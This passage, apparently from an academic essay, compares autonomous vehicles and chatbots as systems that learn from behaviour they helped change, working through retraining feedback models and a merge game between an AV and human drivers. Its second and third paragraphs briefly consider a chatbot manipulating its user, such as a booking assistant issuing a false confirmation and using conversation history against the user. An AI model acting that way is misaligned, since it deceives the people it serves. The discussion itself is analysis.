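An AV and a chatbot can both learn from behaviour that they have helped to change, but the comparison is weaker when it comes to whose interests they serve. A chatbot is supposed to serve its user, so manipulating that user defeats its purpose. An AV serves its passengers and operator. The driver in the next lane is usually neither, and the two compete openly for the same road space.

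Learning more about what the other driver wants therefore does not solve the problem, because an AV can use that knowledge for or against the driver, as it can with estimates of social value orientation. Assistance games avoid this choice by assuming that the human and the machine share the same reward. A version that counts every road user's payoff would still need someone to decide how much weight each payoff gets, and whether right of way matters apart from its effect on the total.

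People can also notice what an AV does to them more easily than what a chatbot does. A driver who has to brake knows at once that a car has cut in and can plan for that next time, but the user of a booking assistant may not discover a false confirmation until the day of the flight. People may therefore be slower to protect themselves from a manipulative chatbot. The chatbot may also have more information to use against them, from a long conversation and a record of earlier ones, whereas an AV usually has only a few seconds to judge a stranger.

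The driving studies are evidence that human behaviour recorded under one policy may not continue under another. They are weaker evidence for any claim about how often chatbots manipulate users.

### Would frequent updates be enough?

Developers could reply that none of this matters much if they update their models often enough. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers the best theoretical support for this view. Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions, which makes people watch them for longer. If *f*\* is the quality of a video and *f*ₜ is the current prediction, retraining gives

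*f*ₜ₊₁ = (*αf*\* + *βf*ₜ)/(1 + *δ*)

Here *α* is the effect of quality, *β* is the effect of the platform's own prediction, and *δ* is a penalty that keeps predictions small. Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 3. Without the penalty, any difference from the stable point triples each time the platform retrains. With *δ* at 5, the difference halves each time, and the predictions settle at one-third of *f*\*. These predictions are too low, but they rank the videos correctly even though the platform's prediction has three times the effect of quality.

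This answers the worry that feedback must always obscure the truth, but it does not help with the yielding AV, whose prediction is already accurate. Its developers need to know how people would behave if it stopped yielding. Hardt shows that developers can work out how strong the feedback is from two successive updates, but only if the predictions change between them. If the AV yields after every update, its developers never get the comparison they need.

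Retraining every day instead of every year would not help either, because yielding appears better than holding at every point as the contest rate climbs from 30% to 80%.

Updating a system very quickly can give people more control over it. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, show that a system that adapts faster than people becomes the follower in a leader–follower game. They cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing software would detect a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on.

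Zrnic and colleagues prove that in one common kind of classification problem, both sides do better when people lead and the system follows. In the merge game, however, the party that commits first gets 3 and the one that adapts gets 1. No single driver can train a whole fleet to yield, but thousands of drivers who each push in to save a few seconds might do so without planning it.

Robust models, which allow for a range of possible behaviour, have the same problem if they use the same range for every policy. If the AV plans for people to contest 90% of the time, it loses 18 seconds by yielding and 27 by holding its right of way, so it still yields. The model has to let people's behaviour depend on the policy, and even then too much caution can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the engineers know that people contest a yielding AV 80% of the time but think they might contest one that holds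 its right of way up to 60% of the time. The worst case for holding is then a loss of 18 seconds, compared with 16 for yielding, so the AV still yields.
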